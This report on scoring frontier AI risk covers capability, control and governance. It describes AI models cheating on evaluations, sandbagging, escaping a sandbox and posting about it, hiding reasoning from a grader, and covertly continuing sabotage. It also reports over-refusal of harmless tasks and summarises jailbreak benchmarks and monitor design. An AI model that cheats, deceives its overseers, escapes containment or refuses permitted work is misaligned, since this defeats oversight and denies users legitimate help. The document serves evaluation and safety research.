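The word "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026) called the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

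Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Further progress in algorithms would make that threshold less useful too, and no training threshold counts the compute a model uses afterwards. AISI's frontier horizon rose sevenfold with a larger test budget and no extra training. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first, if developers make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

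Pretraining loss is a closer proxy for capability. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

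*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting the more capable o3 through. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results.

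### Sandbagging and cheating

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a capability score too low. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to do so, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This finding does not show how often they do so unprompted. Warning signs include a score far below the one predicted from training measurements and erratic results on similar tasks. A faulty test can produce both, so testers first check the setup and read the transcripts. They can then train the model on the task to see whether the missing ability appears, and compare the result with those from other kinds of test. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

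Cheating usually makes the score too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. During one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

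Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses an automated monitor to flag suspicious runs and has staff review transcripts before it publishes capability results. These checks can miss well-hidden cheating, and they take time that testers may not have before a release.

A model's capability score can depend heavily on how evaluators count attempts in which it cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's standard rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to the trade publication R&D World, discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these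 a robust measurement.

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. On a scale from 15 minutes to 40 hours, the standard estimate would score 7.5, with a range from 5.9 to 10, and the other two estimates would exceed the top of the scale. A scorer facing this spread should publish the range and the counting rule, or leave the score blank.

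### Cyber, biological and autonomous abilities in 2026

Public evidence is strongest for cyber. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both models were well ahead of the 4.7-month doubling trend, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether a new, faster trend has begun.

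Newer models have greater general capability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Fable 5 scored 169.9, the later Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and an unreleased internal model from November scored 186.3. The May results are therefore probably a minimum for a cyber score at the end of 2026.

Biology is harder to score from public results. Legal and safety limits force testers to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous steps, and AISI said in December 2025 that it had so far shared its findings mainly with governments and AI companies. Its expert baselines from that year measure knowledge. In October 2026, AISI published a computer-based test of execution, which examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection. The test does not measure how much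 AI helps with laboratory work, so a scorer without a recent uplift study should give biology a wide range or no score.

Some of the most important evidence on autonomous AI research now comes from developers' own work. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. That month Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires AI capabilities to advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause.

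Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR and based this view on the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which she did not work on. METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside scorer can adopt METR's conclusions about the risk but cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

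## Scoring control

A control score rates a model's safeguards, which testers try to remove or bypass when they measure capability. Safeguards can fail separately. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still cheat on its work, and neither behaviour affects whether a thief could copy its weights. Each part of control therefore needs its own score for a specific deployment and date.

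### The parts of control and their units

| Part of control | What testers measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own conduct | How often it cheats, deceives or sabotages work | Share of runs |
| Safeguards against misuse | How hard it is for a user to get dangerous help | Share of requests refused, breaks per attempt, or hours or dollars per break |
| Monitoring and containment | How much harmful activity monitors catch, and whether an agent can leave its permitted environment | Share caught at a stated false-alarm rate; escapes per test |
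| Security of the weights | Who could steal the model | Strongest type of attacker the defences would stop |

Safeguards can also be sorted by where the developer applies them, as in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. Training data filtering and later safety training apply to the model, monitoring and access control apply to the deployment, and testing before release belongs to a governance level. This helps a developer see which levels it has neglected, but it covers only misuse, so a scorer would have to add the model's own behavior and the theft of weights.

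A monitoring score needs both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million daily sessions are harmful, the monitor flags 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless sessions. If staff can review only 1,000 randomly chosen flags a day, they would find about 9 of the 100 harmful sessions.

Public evidence on containment consists mostly of incidents. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped a constrained environment and then posted about its success on public websites. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use of agents, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only during the monitored use that followed. A containment score should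 therefore state how long the test ran, because a clean one-day test is weak evidence about an agent that will work for weeks.

The security of a model's weights is the hardest part for outsiders to score. Developers have good reason to keep their defences private, so outsiders usually depend on an audit or the developer's word. A simple scale would rate defences by the strongest attacker they can stop: an amateur, an organised criminal group or a well-funded state. If the developer publishes the weights, the scorer should enter the lowest rating instead of leaving a blank, because anyone can already obtain them.

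### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI's leaderboard scores misuse safeguards in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of flagship models in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests its safeguards should block. Software produced 1,000 by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

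The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that specialists had reviewed to check that they had little legitimate use, and half were more general requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal for a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set, meaning an attacker could reuse it for most requests in that domain.

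| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is roughly the price of trying one jailbreak divided by the share of jailbreaks that are universal. On Grok 4.5, about one random jailbreak in 16 was universal, so the $58 cost works out to a little under $4 per try, ignoring a correction for jailbreaks that duplicate one another. Where the team found no universal jailbreak, it could give only a lower bound on the cost, because zero successes in 1,000 tries is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

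These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but no particular skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably need very few tries. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target model, which can work better against the best-defended systems. The $14,000 bound therefore applies only to the kind of search the team ran.

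The automated graders made errors too. When staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful breaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, but these errors can't explain a gap as wide as the one between zero and several hundred.

A model's headline price can also hide differences between domains. A jailbreak counted towards the total if it was universal in just one domain. In the technical results, none of the expert's jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on the model as working in every domain tested. Cyber was the cheapest domain, at $24. A scorer worried about biological weapons should use the biology result, which is much better than the headline suggests.

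AISI has measured how hard models are to jailbreak by how long it takes. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a developer can't count on a more capable model being harder to break.

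### Breaks and cheating per attempt

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. Its chemical and biological benchmarks each cover 54 models and include single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. It gathers new attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes.

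Its Reward Hacking benchmark concerns the model's own conduct. Twenty models work as agents on 25 ordinary scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheats. Lower is better on all three tests. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
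| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its biological safeguards broke only about twice as often. A single score for safeguards and conduct would hide that difference. Models from the same developer can also behave very differently. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

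A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one break in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. At 6.2%, it takes 11. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures and providers can close their accounts. It is still useful for showing why a 3% break rate does not mean 97% safety.

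Gray Swan's competitions test models against people who are paid to succeed. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged across 24 models from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Refusals balanced against useful answers

A model that refused every request would get perfect scores on the misuse tests of both FAR.AI and Gray Swan. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, to penalise such a model. The index tests models with harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives the first more weight.

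The index covers 56 models. Four of its five evaluations adapt public tests, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The harms tested include offensive hacking, mass-casualty weapons, self-harm and child safety. The company left out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and political preference.

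The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 98%. If refusals make up two thirds of the score, A gets 86 and B gets 94. A would score higher only if refusals made up more than about 84% of the score. A hospital that needs answers to questions about toxins might prefer B, and a government worried about chemical weapons might choose A.

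### Why the rankings can differ

The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even if every test is accurate, mainly because a jailbreak that works reliably is different from one that works occasionally. For example, every jailbreak might work on a random 5% of requests to model C. Model D might resist 98% of jailbreaks completely, while the remaining 2% work on nine requests out of ten. The average break rate is 5% for C and 1.8% for D, so a test of single attempts would rank D as safer. FAR.AI's method would rank C as safer, because no jailbreak works reliably on C, while an attacker who finds the right one for D can get it to comply with almost any request.

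A model's caution about harmless requests can also affect its score. Fable 5 did very well on FAR.AI's test, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused about 35% of tasks on an exam for agents, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Anthropic set its cyber filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and made this safety margin wider than for earlier models. An index that rewards useful answers would count such blocks against the model.

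The tests also examine different systems. FAR.AI tested only closed models, with their providers' filters in place, whereas the Artificial Analysis index also includes open-weight models run without filters. In Davies' account of AISI's work, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* introduces another measure, the resilience gap, which is the fall in a model's rate of acceptable answers when testers attack it. A model that falls from 99% to 89% has a gap of 10 percentage points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of 5. The attacks affect the second model less, but it still gives far more unacceptable answers, so reports need to include both the gap and the rate under attack.

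The test date can also affect results. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can answer the same prompts differently on different days. SecureBio repeatedly gives models 542 biology prompts written by specialists and scores refusals of hazardous prompts separately from answers to harmless ones. Most results changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57%. FAR.AI's July results and Gray Swan's November results may therefore differ because the models changed, apart from any difference in method.

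### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks treats a trick that produces rude language and one that produces a working cyberattack as equals. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in July, when it restored access to Fable 5 after the June suspension. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

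- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

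Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can then raise the level if the formula understates the danger, for instance because no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it. If they score capability gain at zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a public forum. It works for many kinds of attack, and a user only has to copy it, so breadth, ease and discoverability would all score at or near the maximum. But the model's answers contain nothing that free security tools don't already provide. The capability gain is therefore zero, and under this last rule the jailbreak is CJS-0.

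The developer then releases a more capable model, and the jailbreak still works. The new model gives expert-level help that no public tool can match, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Capability gain now scores 4, the maximum. With full scores on the other axes, the unchanged jailbreak moves from the bottom of the scale to the critical band at the top, CJS-4. A developer that had closed the original report as harmless would need to reopen it before releasing the new model.

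The baseline can also move in the other direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same jailbreak would give them nothing now because every scanner detects the flaw.

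This makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds, but severity ratings also need a fixed reference date, as capability scores do. Otherwise, several developers with poorly protected models could each argue that their own failures add little because the others' models are poorly protected too.

Averaging the levels would also be misleading, because Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the last. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 at CJS-1. Yet a model with one critical jailbreak (CJS-4) and nine low ones (CJS-1) would average 1.3, which looks reassuring. Reporting the highest level still open, and for how many days, would be more informative.

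In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for the wider industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades a jailbreak on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Governments could use a shared scale to compare reports from different developers. The scale would also have the same limit as CVSS, whose base score measures how severe a flaw is but not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

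Severity ratings depend on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Without such channels, a model may have no known critical jailbreaks only because few people have reported on it.

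### Why a refusal rate is not a probability of harm

A refusal rate of 99% does not mean that a model has a 1% chance of causing harm. The rate describes a set of test requests, and its denominator contains no attackers. For one person determined to do harm, a rough calculation would be

chance of harm = chance of getting an answer × chance the answer is correct and useful × chance of completing the remaining steps.

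Suppose an attacker makes 200 independent attempts against a model that refuses 99% of the time. The chance of getting at least one answer is 87%. If one answer in five is good enough and one attacker in a hundred can complete the remaining steps, the chance of harm is about 0.17%. Raising the refusal rate to 99.9% makes each attempt a tenth as likely to get an answer, but the chance of harm falls only to about a fifth of its earlier level, because the chance of getting at least one answer in 200 attempts is still 18%.

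All of these inputs are invented, and their real values are poorly known. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but did not directly check whether they were accurate or how much they would help. Timm and colleagues point to evidence that jailbreaking stops making models' answers worse as the models become more capable, so a scorer can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor advice.

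The calculation also covers only one model. An attacker who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 next. A better refusal rate at one company may therefore reduce the danger from that company's model more than it reduces the danger to the public. The rate is most useful for comparing versions of the same system on the same test, where a sudden fall shows that something has gone wrong.

### Evaluation awareness

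Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for tests of conduct because the model may behave well only while it suspects a test.

According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was higher in scenarios involving resistance to shutdown, work with little supervision, and the discovery of unethical information. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of its written notes, so testers who read only the notes would have missed it.

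The model suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, but this suspicion may not have changed its behaviour in all of them. Suppose testers find misconduct in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the model suspected a test in 290. If suspicion prevented all misconduct, the 10 cases came from the other 710 runs, and the true rate is 1.4%, modestly above the measured 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 80% of the shutdown scenarios, the true rate there would be five times the measured one. An average across all tests can therefore hide the problem in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control.

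AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how much the design of a test can affect the result. The model did not start sabotage on its own when AISI gave it research tasks. When AISI gave it work in which the earlier reasoning and actions were already heading towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and most of those attempts were covert. A conduct score based only on the first test would have missed this, while one based only on the second would have exaggerated how often sabotage occurs in ordinary use, because few tasks begin with sabotage already under way.

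Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Observing real work reduces the problem of models recognising tests, but it exposes people to the model before anyone knows how it will behave. It also depends on monitors catching covert misconduct, so a conduct score from live use can be no more reliable than the monitoring.

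## Scoring governance

A monitor that flags covert misconduct protects people only if someone reads its alerts and has the authority to act on them. A governance score covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who checks the work and what outsiders learn. Raters work mainly from policies, company answers and news reports, so these scores involve more judgment than scores for capability or control.

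### The parts of governance

If tests a week before launch suggest that a model has crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons, what happens next depends on seven parts of governance. The examples below come from the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed for SaferAI. Some companies have since revised theirs.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Who can stop the release? | At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
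| Independent challenge | Who can object, and must anyone listen? | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it |
| Audit | Does anyone check that staff followed the rules and that the controls work? | G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, commits to yearly external audits |
| Board oversight | Can the directors overrule management? | A committee of OpenAI's board oversees safety decisions, and the board may reverse them |
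| Incident reporting | Who learns of a failure, and how soon? | xAI "may" notify law enforcement |
| Protection for those who raise concerns | Can an employee report a problem without losing their job? | Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously |
| Outside verification | Can independent testers report what they find? | None of the twelve companies promises not to interfere with testers' reports |

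The people who make decisions should not be the ones who independently challenge them, because anyone who makes a decision has a stake in defending it. SaferAI could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a decision-maker or an independent challenger. The officer approves releases and also oversees how the company applies its policy. Reporting channels have a similar weakness if complaints go to the person they concern, so Anthropic promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board.

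### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous capabilities; elicitation; human uplift trials; independent review of evaluations; external testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms (9) | Four safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; safety incidents and the response to them; military use |
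| Safety frameworks (4) | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance |
| Existential safety (4) | Strategy; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for outside research |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Company structure and mandate; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy; reporting culture and track record |
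| Information sharing (10) | System prompts; specifications of model behaviour; G7 reporting; EU Code of Practice; Seoul safety commitments; answering the institute's survey; endorsing a statement on superintelligence; reporting incidents to governments; openness about extreme risks; positions on AI safety regulation |

Only one domain has governance in its name, but others also cover parts of it, such as incident reporting under information sharing. Some indicators don't measure governance. The four benchmarks test models, so they are evidence of control. The statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, so endorsing the statement shows a company's policy position.

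The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Not every member of its expert panel graded every domain, and each member decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the panel's grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores. On its scale, an A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

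| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI differ by a full letter on governance, which is harder to explain by rounding. Outsiders can't work out exactly what produced that gap, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Its recommendations give some clues. The institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group,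 and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

A scorer who needs a governance factor should use the governance grade rather than the overall grade, which includes benchmark results that the scorer may already have counted under control. The choice matters for Z.ai, which passes overall but fails on governance.

### SaferAI's study of company frameworks

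Stelling and colleagues' study for SaferAI uses less evidence but examines it in more detail. It covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. The study adapts its 65 weighted criteria from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them under four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

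On most criteria a company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A commitment phrased as "we will" scores higher than one phrased as "we may". One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that had adopted the best provision found at any of the twelve companies for every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

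| Dimension | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. Ten companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. But eight score 0% for having an executive risk officer, seven score 0% for internal audit, and only G42 describes a formal risk committee at management level. The researchers suggest that the gap may be a problem of adoption, since banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements and AI companies could copy them. Risk analysis, where even the ceiling is low, may need methods that don't exist yet.

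For each provision in the ceiling, at least one company was willing to put it in writing, but one company might not be able to make them all work together. Sixteen of the 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five that the study treats as the frontier, and those companies may face less pressure to carry out what they publish. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which ranks third overall and second on governance.

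### One criterion from evidence to score

SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, so readers can trace how a single criterion contributes to the total. One governance criterion is whether a company involves external auditors. A company scores highest if outside experts who are fully independent and have enough access to do the job review its risks, its controls and its adherence to the framework.

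In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It also promised to seek outside experts' input on its assessments. These commitments counted in its favour because they were firm, but the review would not cover whether the safeguards worked, and Anthropic did not specify what access the reviewers would have. SaferAI gave it 75%, meaning that the framework covered the subject well with minor gaps, compared with 90% for G42 and 0% for NVIDIA.

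External audit makes up half of the audit score. Anthropic scored 25% for internal audit, the other half, so its audit score was 50%. The governance score is a weighted average of decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture, and transparency, in that order:

0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 39 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 = 48.7.

This rounds to 49%. Averaging it with Anthropic's 26%, 21% and 41% on the other dimensions gives the overall 34%.

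External audit therefore determines 2.5% of a company's overall score. If Anthropic had let auditors test whether its safeguards worked and had earned full marks, its governance score would have risen by 2.5 points and its overall score by about 0.6. The 75% it received is a judgment, and a stricter rater could give 50% on the same evidence, arguing that a review limited to procedure leaves an important gap.

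### Documents and conduct

The main objection to these scores is that they rate a company's documents rather than its conduct. A company can promise a lot and do little, or take precautions that it never writes down. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about its risks. xAI had also committed to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's tests and limits. A high score also doesn't show that a promised process is good. A company could earn marks for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence.

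The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this problem by looking beyond the frameworks to how companies behave. It considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but finds that Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. SaferAI gave Meta 0% for speak-up culture because Meta's framework doesn't cover the subject.

Wider evidence can also change how companies rank. The institute puts Google DeepMind above Meta on governance, while SaferAI puts it slightly below, with 12% to Meta's 15%. SaferAI marks Google DeepMind down for referring to governance bodies without naming them. Neither rater has inside access to the companies. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it does not assess investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

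### Changes to pause commitments

A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security. It removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in version 3 of the policy, from February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers think these changes have undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

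The case for the changes is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage cautious developers in this way. Anthropic also publicly explained its revision at length, and SaferAI contrasts this with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

Critics answer that if each company matches its safeguards to its competitors', one company's lower standards will lead the others to lower theirs. A joint pause would avoid this. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to move first, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether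 the conditions had been met.

SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3, so its score does not reflect the change, and an updated score might barely differ. Anthropic got 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, which makes up 3.25% of the overall score. If SaferAI cut that to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total of 34% would fall by only 1.6 points. A reader who looks only at the total could miss the loss of what many people regarded as the policy's most important promise. A governance score should therefore come with a list of withdrawn commitments and the company's stated reasons for withdrawing them.

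### The dismissals at OpenAI

Conduct can be hard to score even when it is public. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

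The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. The researcher said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

If OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule that a company with valuable secrets needs. If the researchers are right, it punished people for dealing with an outside evaluator, which would lower its scores for protecting those who raise concerns and for outside verification. The public accounts don't settle the question, so a rater can give OpenAI a range of scores on those two parts, state that the facts are in dispute, and narrow the range if more evidence comes out.

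OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect the dismissals, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. SaferAI had earlier given the company 25% for its speak-up culture, noting that its framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. That score is not evidence that OpenAI retaliated in October, but a clear commitment would have given outsiders a standard for judging what it did.

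### Checking and enforcing commitments

Published commitments are worth scoring because outsiders can check them. The missing model card for Grok 4 counts as a broken promise only because xAI had promised one. Outsiders can also compare versions of a framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In some places, including California, regulators can also penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks.

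Penalties work only for precise commitments, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. They may even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises less has less to violate. Scores that reward firm wording have the opposite effect, although a poor score probably worries a company less than a fine would.

Independent audits would answer more of the objection, because auditors can compare a company's promises with its practice. Until such audits are common, scorers can report commitments and conduct separately. If one company scores 80 for commitments and 40 for conduct, and another scores 40 and 80, both average 60. But the first needs to keep its promises, while the second could improve by making its good practice binding.

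### National readiness

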